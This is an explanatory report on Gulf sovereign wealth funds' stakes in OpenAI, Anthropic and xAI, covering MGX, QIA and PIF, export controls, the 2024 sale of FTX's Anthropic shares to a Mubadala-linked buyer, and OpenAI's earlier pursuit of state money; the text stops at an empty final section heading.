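# Gulf Sovereign Investment in OpenAI and Anthropic

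## The Gulf funds, the labs and the concerns

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are American frontier labs, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Both have argued in public that authoritarian states must not gain power over advanced AI. Since 2024 both have also taken money from funds that belong to Gulf monarchies. Both have taken it from Abu Dhabi, the wealthiest of the seven emirates in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Anthropic has also taken it from Qatar. OpenAI has also agreed to use computing power built in Abu Dhabi. A third lab, Elon Musk's xAI, has taken money from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Saudi Arabia.

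### Why the labs need outside capital

A frontier lab has to pay to develop a model long before customers pay to use it. Much of the money goes to compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. Google and Meta can cover this with advertising revenue, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business to fund them, so they sell shares. The amounts have grown very fast. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, with the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among the main backers. In February 2026 Anthropic raised $30 billion, in March OpenAI raised $122 billion, and in May Anthropic raised another $65 billion. AI companies had raised $416.6 billion in 2026 by 1 July, most of it going to these two labs, according to figures from the data firm Dealroom in Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026).

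Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on compute by mid-2026, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). One investor described "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt.

Unlike most private investors, sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) can invest on this scale round after round. But the size of a round is a poor guide to how much the Gulf contributed. MGX co-led Anthropic's $30 billion round and OpenAI's $122 billion round with other investors, and the totals do not show how much it invested.

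### The investors and who runs them

MGX holds stakes in all three labs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reports that Abu Dhabi decided in 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, that it needed a dedicated AI investor, and puts the fund's target at more than $100 billion in assets. The emirate's council on AI and advanced technology announced the company in March 2024. The UAE Embassy's official notice, *Abu Dhabi Launches Comprehensive Global Investment Strategy on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), names Mubadala and G42 as founding partners. Nagraj's *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (2026) reports that MGX closed its first fund for outside investors at $49 billion in July 2026, with interest from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MGX therefore now invests some outside money, although Abu Dhabi's people still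 choose where it goes.

Mubadala is an older and broader sovereign wealth fund, with $385 billion in assets according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Mubadala records growth in assets proceeds and deployments in 2025*. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, chairs its board, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad. G42 is an operating company rather than a fund. It builds data centres and develops AI products, and it is building the campus that OpenAI will use. Microsoft owns a minority stake in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on its board, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Mubadala, G42 and MGX have some leaders in common. Khaldoon Al Mubarak runs Mubadala, is vice-chair of MGX and sits on G42's board. Peng Xiao, G42's chief executive, attends MGX's board meetings.

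Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a brother of the UAE's president, chairs both MGX and G42. He is also the deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and the UAE's national security adviser, so a lab that takes money from MGX is dealing with a chairman who is in charge of his country's security policy. He also chaired the council that created MGX, according to Aletihad. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi rolls $263B sovereign wealth fund ADQ into new investment vehicle* (2026) reports that he heads the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund of about $1 trillion, and the listed conglomerate International Holding Company. He used to chair ADQ, another state fund, which Abu Dhabi folded into a new vehicle under its crown prince in January 2026. Lunate, an asset manager with backers close to him, has invested in OpenAI.

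Qatar has one large fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), with assets of about $580 billion. The Amir, Sheikh Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, appoints its board and chief executive and chairs the council that approves its investment policy, according to QIA's *Santiago Principles Self-Assessment* (2025), in which the fund assesses itself against a voluntary code for sovereign wealth funds. The board he named in 2026 includes the ministers of finance, energy and commerce, according to Doha News' *Qatar Amir issues decree to reshuffle Qatar Investment Authority board* (2026). QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

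Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) is larger still, at more than $900 billion. Crown Prince and Prime Minister Mohammed bin Salman chairs its board (PIF, 2026). PIF's main link to the frontier labs is Humain, a Saudi AI company that it backs and that has invested in xAI.

### What the Gulf states say they want

The funds present themselves as patient investors preparing their countries for a time after oil. PIF's stated task is to transform the Saudi economy and earn sustainable returns. QIA invests the state's surpluses for future generations and says it does so "without political considerations". The Amir appoints QIA's board and ministers sit on it, so this stated policy is hardly a safeguard, but state control of a fund does not prove that any particular purchase was political. At MGX's first board meeting, Tahnoon said its purpose was to support a "prosperous, sustainable and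 interconnected world", according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs inaugural MGX board meeting*.

Emirati officials were more concrete with a group of American scholars who visited in late 2024. Four of the scholars described the trip in *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Government strategists told them that AI should supply a fifth of the country's non-oil output by 2031. Officials also insisted that they had sided with the United States on AI and would remove Chinese technology from their AI sector, even at some cost to Emirati firms. They accepted the security case for American limits on chip sales but complained about how Washington applied them. The UAE embassy helped arrange the visit, so what the scholars heard partly reflects how the government wanted to be seen.

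A non-Emirati official told two of the paper's authors that Tahnoon expects AI to do any human-level job in the near future and sees this as a revolution in national security as well as in the economy. The account is second-hand, and Tahnoon had made no public statement on the point. If it is accurate, he sees a stake in a frontier lab as more than a financial investment.

### Four kinds of tie

The term "Gulf deals" covers at least four kinds of transaction, each of which exposes a lab to different risks.

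A lab can raise money by selling shares to a fund. The lab spends the money as it likes, and the contract determines what the fund gets beyond a financial return. A passive stake gives the fund no board seat, technical access or say in decisions.

A Gulf fund can also pay for data centres in the United States. In January 2025 OpenAI announced the Stargate Project, a plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, and MGX was one of the four initial equity funders. MGX later joined a consortium that bought Aligned Data Centers, an American operator, for $40 billion. Such investments give the fund a share of the infrastructure but not of the lab, and the chips stay under American jurisdiction.

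Compute placed in the Gulf, by contrast, is on the territory of the host state, which controls the ground, the power supply and the police. The main example is Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI and other American companies. If a lab runs its best models at such a site, it has to keep their weights there too. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them has the model. The data centres could also be attacked. During the US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian forces bombed Amazon data centres in the UAE and Bahrain, as Phenomenal World notes.

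Finally, a lab can sell services to Gulf governments and companies, which requires neither an investment nor a building. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* (2026) reports that, according to internet domain records, G42 and MGX had both set up their systems so that staff could use Anthropic's tools. This is limited evidence that such sales already happen. The records don't show what the staff use Claude for, and it could be ordinary office work.

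### Export controls

Of these ties, compute in the Gulf depends most directly on the US government's permission. US export controls restrict which countries and companies may receive sensitive American technology, including the most advanced AI chips, most of which are designed by the American company Nvidia. Exporters apply for licences to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can refuse, limit the quantity or attach conditions, such as security measures at the data centre. Late in 2024 the government reportedly approved a shipment of Nvidia's H100 chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft operates. The Biden administration then set detailed limits on chip exports in its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. President Trump rescinded the framework in May 2025, on the day he landed in Riyadh, and reached a chip agreement with the UAE on the same tour.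 In November the government licensed exports of up to 35,000 units of Nvidia's newer GB300 to Saudi Arabia and tens of thousands to G42. These controls don't apply to share sales, so a lab doesn't need a chip licence to accept investment from MGX.

### Three concerns

The simplest objection to Gulf money is that the returns enrich repressive rulers. The State Department's human rights report for 2024, quoted by The Intercept, found credible accounts of disappearances and arbitrary detention in the UAE, and of repression aimed at people in other countries. The watchdog Freedom House gives the country 18 points out of 100. The UAE has no political parties or free press. Shares in a successful lab make the people who run this system richer. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that, after Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, an MGX spokesperson put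 the fund's paper gain on its stake at about $20 billion.

MGX's gain on Anthropic is a little over one per cent of the state wealth under Tahnoon, which an estimate cited by CSIS put at $1.5 trillion at the start of 2025. MGX would also have earned something on the same money elsewhere. The objection holds as a principle about whom one is willing to do business with, but it is weaker as a claim about consequences because the UAE could already afford whatever surveillance it wanted.

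The Emirati state has a record of digital surveillance. In 2019 the New York Times exposed ToTok, a messaging app, as an Emirati surveillance tool. A year later Bill Marczak, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, tied the app to Tahnoon and G42. DarkMatter, a state-controlled firm that hacked journalists and activists, was dissolved after a scandal, and G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of it. This history matters more when a lab sells services or places compute in the country than when it sells shares, because a state that already sifts its critics' messages by machine has more use for a better model than for more money.

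A second worry is influence over the lab itself. Even an investor with no vote can have influence if the lab is counting on it for the next funding round. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in a 2025 internal memo that Gulf investors would gain "some soft power". The Intercept, though scathing about the company, judges MGX's stake to be relatively small and its influence limited because the fund bought in late. QIA, however, calls itself an "engaged and active shareholder" that votes its shares and raises questions of management with the companies it owns. That general policy fits poorly with the idea of a silent partner, though QIA's rights at any one lab depend on the contract.

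Gulf investment can also affect what a lab leaves unsaid, or how far others believe what it says. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that Abu Dhabi's part-ownership suggests Anthropic's case against authoritarian AI is "more based on a cynical policy position" than on sincere conviction. The ownership alone doesn't show whether he is right, because a sincere company that badly needed the money might have made the same sale. But Tokson largely agrees with Anthropic on chip exports to China. If the investment makes even an ally doubt the company's motives, it damages the company's credibility whether or not MGX ever asks for anything.

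The third concern is that the host state, or China through it, could gain access to chips and models. This applies mainly to compute in the Gulf. CSIS explains that users can reach AI chips over a network, so unauthorised customers can use them even if the hardware never leaves the data centre. Model weights stored abroad are easier to steal if the data centre's security is poor.

The fear about China rests largely on G42's past. The company held shares in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and ran Huawei equipment in its data centres. It told the visiting scholars that it had sold its Chinese holdings in November 2023 and scrapped Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said that their staff had watched Huawei machines being removed. The claim about hardware looks solid, but the divestment looks much less so. According to a 2024 news report that the scholars cite,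 the shares passed to Lunate, which Tahnoon also oversees. Other Emirati companies kept their Chinese partners. The state telecoms group e& signed a new agreement with Huawei in February 2024, and as of 2021 it owned 40 per cent of Khazna, the main developer of Microsoft's AI data centres in the country.

The scholars toured one G42 data centre. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched normal American commercial standards, and the scholars found nothing to contradict this. They doubted whether commercial standards will protect against state-sponsored thieves as models grow more capable, including at sites in the United States.

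### What the labs had published

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in the Washington Post in July 2024 that the world faced a choice between AI led by "the United States and allied nations" and AI controlled by authoritarian governments that would use it to entrench and extend their power. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as writing, "There is no third option." Altman named Russia and China, and warned that authoritarian governments would spend enormous sums to overtake the American lead. He called for tighter security, far more data centres and power plants, and a "commercial diplomacy policy" to cover export controls and foreign investment. That week he also told Axios that Washington was not treating the matter seriously enough (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

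The article leaves open whether Abu Dhabi belongs in the coalition Altman wanted, since the UAE is both a partner of the United States and an autocracy. If membership depends on alliances, a deal with MGX helps to build the coalition, but if it depends on the kind of government, the deal gives the opposing side an ownership stake. OpenAI accepted MGX's investment that October.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate" and that democracies therefore had to be strong enough to "set the terms" for the arrival of powerful AI. He wanted this both to keep authoritarian states from overpowering democracies and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. The second reason applies whether or not a country is friendly to Washington. He expected AI to make propaganda and surveillance much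 more effective, and called both "major tools in the autocrat's toolkit".

His remedy was an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. That would give the coalition military superiority. It would then offer the benefits of AI to a growing group of other countries in exchange for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. A Gulf monarchy might want those benefits, but a state that outlaws political parties could hardly support such efforts in good faith. Anthropic took the same position after the Paris AI summit of February 2025, when it said that democratic societies must lead in AI and urged governments to focus more on the supply chain, including chips.

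Altman at least listed foreign investment among the things governments should regulate. Amodei's strategy covered chips, military strength and the sharing of benefits, but had no rule on who could own shares in the companies that build the models.

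## The sale of FTX's Anthropic shares, 2024

Anthropic had faced the question of who could own its shares seven months before Amodei's essay appeared. In March 2024, a company tied to Mubadala agreed to buy about $500 million of them from FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of Anthropic's earliest investors.

### How the shares came up for sale

Bankman-Fried put $500 million into Anthropic in late 2021, when it was little known. He and Amodei moved in the same tech circles and both worried about the risks of powerful AI, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*. The money bought 13.56 per cent of the company. As Anthropic issued shares to later investors, the stake shrank to 7.84 per cent, a figure PYMNTS's *Judge Approves FTX Proposal to Sell Stake in Anthropic*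 takes from Reuters.

FTX collapsed in November 2022, after a run on deposits exposed an $8 billion shortfall in customer funds. Bankman-Fried is serving 25 years in prison for fraud. The administrators who took over had to sell FTX's assets to repay its creditors, and the Anthropic stake was among the most valuable assets left.

In February 2024 FTX's bankruptcy estate asked the Delaware bankruptcy court for permission to sell its Anthropic shares. It wanted the option to sell in portions, at suitable times after Anthropic's own fundraising, according to Blockworks' *FTX wants to unload $1.4B Anthropic stake*. Judge John Dorsey agreed on 22 February. Press reports at the time valued Anthropic at either $15 billion or $18.4 billion, and the stake was worth more than $1 billion at either valuation, according to Bloomberg's *FTX Cash Pile of $6.4 Billion Set to Jump* (2024). A lawyer for some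 creditors objected, and the parties resolved the objection by adding language about creditors' rights to the order. FTX's lawyer told the court that the estate was selling everything it had and "putting the money in the bank", according to The Block's *Judge approves FTX plan to sell $1B stake in AI startup Anthropic*.

The investment bank Perella Weinberg ran the sale. Several sovereign wealth funds were reportedly interested, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic founders block Saudi Arabia from buying FTX-owned stake*.

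### Anthropic's say over the buyers

Anthropic's founders had no part in running the sale but could reject a buyer, according to a CNBC report of 22 March 2024 summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI rival Anthropic seeks new investors*. Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024), the contract between the FTX company holding the shares and the buyers, broadly supports this account. It included Anthropic's consent among the papers for each transfer and required every buyer to join Anthropic's existing shareholder agreements, including one on voting and one on first refusal. A right of first refusal normally lets a company or its current investors buy the shares by matching an outsider's offer. The contract does not set out the grounds on which Anthropic could withhold consent, so it is unclear how broad the veto was.

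CNBC's sources said that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi money, and one of them said that its executives had cited national security. The story spread widely, and Goldman (2024) was still repeating it that September in *Sam Altman’s quest for cheap AI power*. It is less well supported than the number of articles suggests, because they all rely on CNBC, whose sources were anonymous, as The Block's *OpenAI rival Anthropic selling FTX stake but Saudi buyers left out* makes clear. It is not known whether a Saudi fund had made an offer or Anthropic simply told the bankers not to bring one. Goldman also mistakenly places the refusal in Anthropic's "last funding round", when the estate was in fact selling existing shares.

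### ATIC's purchase

The estate signed and filed its agreement with the first group of buyers on 22 March, the same day as the CNBC report. It covered 24 purchasers and about 29.5 million shares at $30.0045 each, for a total of $884 million. ATIC Third International Investment Company, with "Mubadala" in brackets after its name, was at the top of the list. It bought 16,664,167 shares, which cost within two dollars of $500 million, so ATIC had evidently decided on the sum first.

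ATIC was the largest buyer, with 57 per cent of the shares in that sale. The trading firm Jane Street was second, with a fifth as many shares as ATIC, and the Ford Foundation bought a hundredth as many. ATIC's purchase amounted to a little under 3 per cent of Anthropic.

The estate sold its remaining 15 million or so shares in a second sale for $452 million, at about the same price per share. The venture capital fund G Squared was the largest buyer, according to Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*. The two sales raised about $1.34 billion in total.

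ATIC's shares probably carried no votes, but the evidence is thin. CryptoSlate, relaying CNBC, described them as "class B" shares without voting rights. The contract identifies them as Series B Preferred Stock, a label that usually refers to a funding round and doesn't show whether the shares can vote. The buyers' duty to join Anthropic's voting agreement doesn't settle the question either. Such agreements commit shareholders to vote in certain ways, for instance when electing directors, but a company may have every investor sign one whether or not their shares can currently vote. The answer would be in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation of January 2024, which the contract lists but does not reproduce.

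The contract gave ATIC no board seat and no access to Anthropic's technology. The buyers took the shares "as is" and accepted that the estate might have information about Anthropic that it hadn't shared. Buyers holding at least half of the shares in the sale could act for the whole group, and ATIC alone held more than half. But this power covered only the buyers' joint dealings with the estate, such as agreeing to call off the deal, not how Anthropic was run. If the report about votes is right, ATIC's stake was almost entirely passive.

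### Why Saudi Arabia and not Abu Dhabi?

Anthropic has given no public explanation of the difference, and the obvious candidates don't fit well.

The form of government can't explain why Saudi Arabia and the UAE were treated differently, since both are autocratic monarchies and Amodei's later warnings apply to both. Human rights probably don't explain it either. Goldman writes that Saudi Arabia's record had led some companies to turn down its money, but CNBC's source cited national security, and the UAE had its own record of surveillance and detention.

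National security, the stated reason, is also the most puzzling one. The main American worry about the Gulf in 2024 was that advanced technology would leak to China, and Abu Dhabi was the more obvious concern because G42 had past ties to Huawei and ByteDance. Mubadala is separate from G42, but the two were close enough to found MGX together in the same month as the FTX sale.

Anthropic may have had good reasons that never became public. It may have taken advice from the US government, or seen Mubadala as an experienced financial investor that would leave it alone. It may also have thought that Saudi money would do more damage to its reputation, in which case "national security" was a polite way of saying so. Published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic distinguished between Saudi Arabia and the UAE, rather than between democracies and autocracies or between private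 and state money, so outsiders had no principle for predicting how it would treat the next Gulf fund.

### Was this Gulf investment in Anthropic?

ATIC's $500 million went to the FTX estate and then to FTX's creditors, so it added nothing to Anthropic's budget for chips or anything else. Anthropic therefore never came to depend on ATIC's money, and ATIC could not ask for favours in return for it.

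The sale was a Gulf investment in Anthropic in the sense that a company tied to an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund came to own nearly 3 per cent of the lab and stood to profit if its value rose. The objection that Gulf stakes enrich repressive rulers applies as much to existing shares as to newly issued ones.

Anthropic was partly responsible for the sale to ATIC. It did not seek out ATIC, but ATIC needed its consent to complete the purchase, and if CNBC's report about the Saudis was right, Anthropic was willing to refuse a buyer. Refusing ATIC too would have cost Anthropic little directly. FTX's creditors would have lost money, but only if the bankers could not sell the shares elsewhere at a similar price. That was a real possibility, since ATIC's order alone was larger than the entire second sale. Anthropic received no money from the sale, so a need for capital cannot explain its consent.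 It found Gulf ownership acceptable, at least by Abu Dhabi and probably without voting rights.

Most later accounts omit this purchase. When MGX joined Anthropic's funding round in February 2026, the business newsletter EnterpriseAM called the Qatar Investment Authority the lab's only known Middle Eastern backer until then. MGX did buy in late, as The Intercept pointed out, but the emirate had owned part of Anthropic since 2024, when it bought shares at about a twentieth of the February 2026 valuation.

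### What the shares became

Another Gulf buyer was DAMAC Group, chaired by the Dubai property developer Hussain Sajwani, which paid $50 million for about 1.67 million of FTX's Anthropic shares. According to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*, his chief investment officer called him at 11:30 one night in 2024 with only a couple of hours left to bid. DAMAC Group (2024) announced the purchase that July. The firm is not on the March list of buyers, so it presumably bought in the second sale or through someone else's fund. Sajwani says the stake was worth about $3 billion in November 2026, just after Anthropic's stock market debut.

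The $3 billion is 60 times the original $50 million, and the same multiple would make ATIC's $500 million worth $30 billion. This estimate assumes that ATIC paid the same price as Sajwani and sold nothing, and that the whole $3 billion grew out of the $50 million.

The first assumption holds, since both buyers paid about $30 a share. The third is wrong because Sajwani has bought more Anthropic shares in every funding round since, and he hasn't disclosed what he spent in total. His multiple of 60 therefore compares the value of all his shares with the cost of only the first ones he bought.

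The share price gives a better multiple. Anthropic closed at $97.17 on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, and appears to have split its shares ten for one between the FTX sale and the listing. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026), an AI-generated article, puts FTX's old stake at $43.28 billion at that price, or about 445 million shares, ten times the number the estate sold. Forbes's estimate of Sajwani's stake, which Gulf News quotes, also makes sense only if there was a split of about that size. On that basis, one share bought for $30.0045 had become ten worth $971.70, a multiple of a little over 32.

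| Shares bought from FTX | Number in 2024 | Paid | Value at the close on 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATIC | 16.66 million | $500 million | $16.2 billion |
| Sajwani | 1.67 million | $50 million | $1.6 billion |
| All buyers | about 44.5 million | $1.34 billion | $43.3 billion |

If ATIC kept all the shares it bought, they were worth about $16 billion, roughly half of what Sajwani's multiple suggests. Forbes puts Sajwani's whole stake at $1.9 billion, with nearly three-quarters of it from FTX, which is much closer to the table's figure than to his own. These values are also unstable. The stock fell 9 per cent the next day, which would have cut the value of ATIC's holding by about $1.5 billion, three times what ATIC originally paid for it.

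Anthropic's valuation rose from about $18 billion to $1.7 trillion, far more than its share price did, because the company issued many new shares. If ATIC never bought or sold any shares, this dilution would have reduced its stake from nearly 3 per cent to about 1 per cent.

It is uncertain whether ATIC kept its shares. It declared in the contract that it was buying for its own account and not to resell, but this standard clause does not rule out a lawful sale later. Grigera Naón, writing in the week of the debut, lists the Mubadala-linked vehicle among the buyers about to benefit from the windfall, which would imply that it still held the shares. But he also attributes the entire $1.34 billion purchase to Jane Street, so his article is weak evidence.

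The shares may have moved to MGX. Varghese reports that MGX already held a stake before it co-led the February 2026 round, and Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) described the fund as "adding to its commitment". A profit of nearly $16 billion on ATIC's shares would also account for most of the $20 billion gain that MGX reported at the listing. This is an inference from the size of the numbers, and neither fund has publicly confirmed a transfer. Anthropic probably knows whether the shares moved, because it restricted their transfer.

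## OpenAI's search for Gulf capital

OpenAI sought state money itself, starting years before it released ChatGPT. Anthropic's first known Gulf shareholders acquired their stakes through another company's bankruptcy.

Most of what outsiders know about the early part of that search comes from The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Sam Altman. Its reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, interviewed more than a hundred people and drew on notes by Amodei, who left OpenAI in 2020 to found Anthropic, and Page Hedley, OpenAI's former policy and ethics adviser. Notes are usually better evidence than memories, but Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival, where Jack Clark, another important witness, also works. Altman disputes some of the account and says he doesn't recall other parts.

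### The countries plan

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit with an uncertain income. Elon Musk had offered to cover any shortfall in donations toward an initial $1 billion, but he was demanding majority control, and he left early the next year. Around this time Hedley gave the executives a presentation on avoiding an AI arms race. He proposed a coalition of labs that would eventually work with an international body resembling NATO. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, a co-founder who is now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help OpenAI raise money and win.

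According to several interviews and documents from the time, Brockman suggested that OpenAI could instead play world powers, including China and Russia, off against one another, perhaps by starting a bidding war. Staff came to call this the "countries plan". Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said the goal was to create a prisoner's dilemma. Every government might prefer that none of them paid OpenAI, but each would pay for fear that its rivals might get far better AI. Clark said the plan "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". OpenAI's founders had set out to reduce the dangers of AI, but this plan would have used those dangers to raise money.

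Executives discussed the approach with at least one potential donor, and staff heard about it at a company meeting. Later that month, several employees talked about quitting, and the executives dropped the approach. Hedley thought Altman always gave more weight to the prospect of losing staff than to the chance of causing a war between great powers.

OpenAI disputes this account. Brockman maintains that he never seriously considered auctioning AI models to governments. A company representative said that people had discussed ways to encourage cooperation between nations, similar to an International Space Station for AI, and called any other description ridiculous. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders against* points out that former employees contradict this. Both sides agree that executives talked about involving several governments, but they disagree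 about whether rivalry between those governments was the aim and how serious the talk was. The documents and Clark's recollection support the former employees' account of the rivalry. The plan was more than a passing remark, since it reached a donor and a company meeting, but The New Yorker describes no offer to any government.

The plan did not single out the Gulf, but Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026) discussed it alongside Altman's later Gulf ties as a national security matter in an interview for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The connection is reasonable because in both cases OpenAI looked to governments for money that private donors and investors might not provide.

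### Saudi Arabia

In January 2018 Altman hosted a weekend gathering in Los Angeles on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human mental abilities. The guests included at least seven billionaires and Omar Al Olama, the UAE's minister for AI. Altman proposed a global cryptocurrency that holders could exchange for the AGI's attention. Amodei called the idea absurd in his notes and wondered whether Vladimir Putin would end up owning some of the tokens. His concern raised the question of who should be allowed to own a share of a lab's success, which his 2024 essay did not address.

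According to Hedley, Altman met Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince, in 2016 and afterwards called him a friend. In September 2018 Hedley recorded Altman as saying he was trying to decide whether OpenAI would ever take "tens of billions" from PIF, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

The next month, a Saudi hit squad murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, reportedly on the crown prince's orders. A week later, news broke that Altman had joined the advisory board of Neom, a city the crown prince planned to build in the desert. Clark told Altman he could not be on the board. Altman defended the appointment at first, then left as the crown prince's role became clearer. A policy consultant he asked for advice said Altman still wanted to know whether he could somehow get the money. By this account, Altman asked about export controls and sanctions but never whether taking the money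 was wrong. The consultant is anonymous, and the remark is a hostile summary of a private conversation.

### The chip venture

By then Altman was also interested in the UAE. He visited Abu Dhabi in June 2023, met Al Olama and other officials, and described a future in which the Middle East would play a "central role" in AI. That autumn he began quietly recruiting for a new company, which people involved came to call ChipCo. The plan was for Gulf states to invest tens of billions of dollars in the company, which would build chip factories and data centres, some of them in the Middle East.

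The plan grew as Altman promoted it. OODA Loop's *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make A.I. Flow Like Electricity*, which summarises a New York Times report based on accounts from nine people close to the talks, says that he pitched it to investors in the UAE, chip makers in Asia and officials in Washington. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported a target of $5 trillion to $7 trillion, and Altman joked on Twitter about raising it to $8 trillion.

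No Gulf state could have paid for that. The state wealth under Sheikh Tahnoon, about $1.5 trillion, would have covered less than a third of even the lower figure. OpenAI's own commitments for chips and data centres had passed $665 billion by July 2026, according to The Information, cited in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That is about a tenth of $7 trillion. The trillions are best read as an estimate of what a new worldwide chip industry might cost, with Gulf money paying for the start.

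Many OpenAI employees learned of the plan from the Journal's article. Altman told an internal meeting that the safety teams had been "looped in". Jan Leike, who co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people, sent a message urging him not to suggest falsely that those teams had approved the plan. A member of the board at the time said that, to their knowledge, the directors had not known about it either. James Bradbury, a researcher whom Altman tried to recruit, turned him down because he thought the plan would work and wasn't sure he wanted it to.

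### Why the Biden administration held back

The administration required White House approval for exports of sensitive technology, so Altman could not build in the Gulf without it. Officials worried mainly that China might get access to the chips, and American technology had reportedly leaked from the UAE to Beijing before. The New Yorker also raises the danger that a Gulf ruler could seize an American-owned data centre and use it to train his own powerful models.

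The Commerce Department opposed the factories, and one of its leaders told Altman, "We're not going to be building advanced chips in the U.A.E."

Some officials also distrusted Altman. He often made grand claims in meetings, such as that a network of fusion reactors would be powering the AI boom by 2026. One senior official said that his "transactional relationships", mainly with the Emiratis, had raised concerns. When Altman sought a security clearance to join classified discussions of AI policy, staff at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that helped with the process, also expressed concern. One of them wrote that he was raising "hundreds of billions of dollars" from foreign governments and that the UAE had given him a car. Altman withdrew his application.

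Altman has not said what Tahnoon gave him. He told The New Yorker that he and other OpenAI staff must disclose to the company any gift from a potential business partner. In 2024 he took two employees to visit Tahnoon on his yacht, and he later publicly called him a "dear personal friend." The friendship makes it harder for outsiders to trust Altman's judgment of the Emiratis as investors, especially since he runs the company to which he must disclose gifts. It does not prove that he gave them better terms.

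### MGX becomes a shareholder

Abu Dhabi created MGX in March 2024, a month after the news of the trillion-dollar target. That October, MGX joined OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round, which valued the company at $157 billion. The investment avoided most of the Commerce Department's earlier concerns because it sent no chips to the Gulf.

| Date | Deal | Size | OpenAI's valuation | MGX's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
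| October 2024 | New shares | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Among the main backers |
| January 2025 | Stargate Project, data centres in the United States | $500 billion planned over four years | Not applicable | One of four initial equity funders |
| October 2025 | Existing shares sold by current and former staff | About $6.6 billion | $500 billion | One of the buyers |
| March 2026 | New shares | $122 billion | $852 billion | Co-lead |
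| Autumn 2026 | New shares | $15 billion by 12 November, possibly rising to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion before the new money | Part of a group of UAE investors |

Stargate grew out of the chip venture. The New Yorker reported that Altman and Donald Trump discussed a version of ChipCo when they spoke for 25 minutes shortly before Trump's inauguration, and that the announcement was timed to let Trump claim the credit. Altman announced the Stargate Project at the White House the day after the inauguration. Its initial funders were MGX, OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle. Stargate brought Gulf money to the United States instead of sending American technology to the Gulf, as the earlier plan would have done. This met most of the Biden officials' objections, which had been about where the chips would be. It also gave MGX an interest in the data centres that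 OpenAI needs, as well as in OpenAI.

The money from the October 2025 deal went to the current and former OpenAI employees who sold their shares, not to OpenAI. Similarly, when ATIC bought Anthropic shares from FTX, the money went to FTX rather than Anthropic.

MGX's total investment in OpenAI is unclear. The Stargate announcement did not include the amount each funder would contribute. Varghese gives the size of the March 2026 round but not how much MGX contributed. He calls MGX's participation the fund's "fifth follow-on investment" in OpenAI. Taken literally, this means six investments, but the table shows only three purchases of OpenAI shares. MGX may count the instalments of one round separately, or it may have made other purchases that attracted little notice. Lunate, the asset manager with backers close to Tahnoon, also holds OpenAI shares, so MGX's stake is only part of Abu Dhabi's.

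MGX co-led the March round but must have supplied less than a tenth of the money, so OpenAI hardly depended on it that spring. Amazon ($50 billion), Nvidia ($30 billion) and SoftBank ($30 billion) had already committed $110 billion of the total in February, which left about $12 billion for everyone else, including Microsoft and MGX.

### The autumn 2026 round

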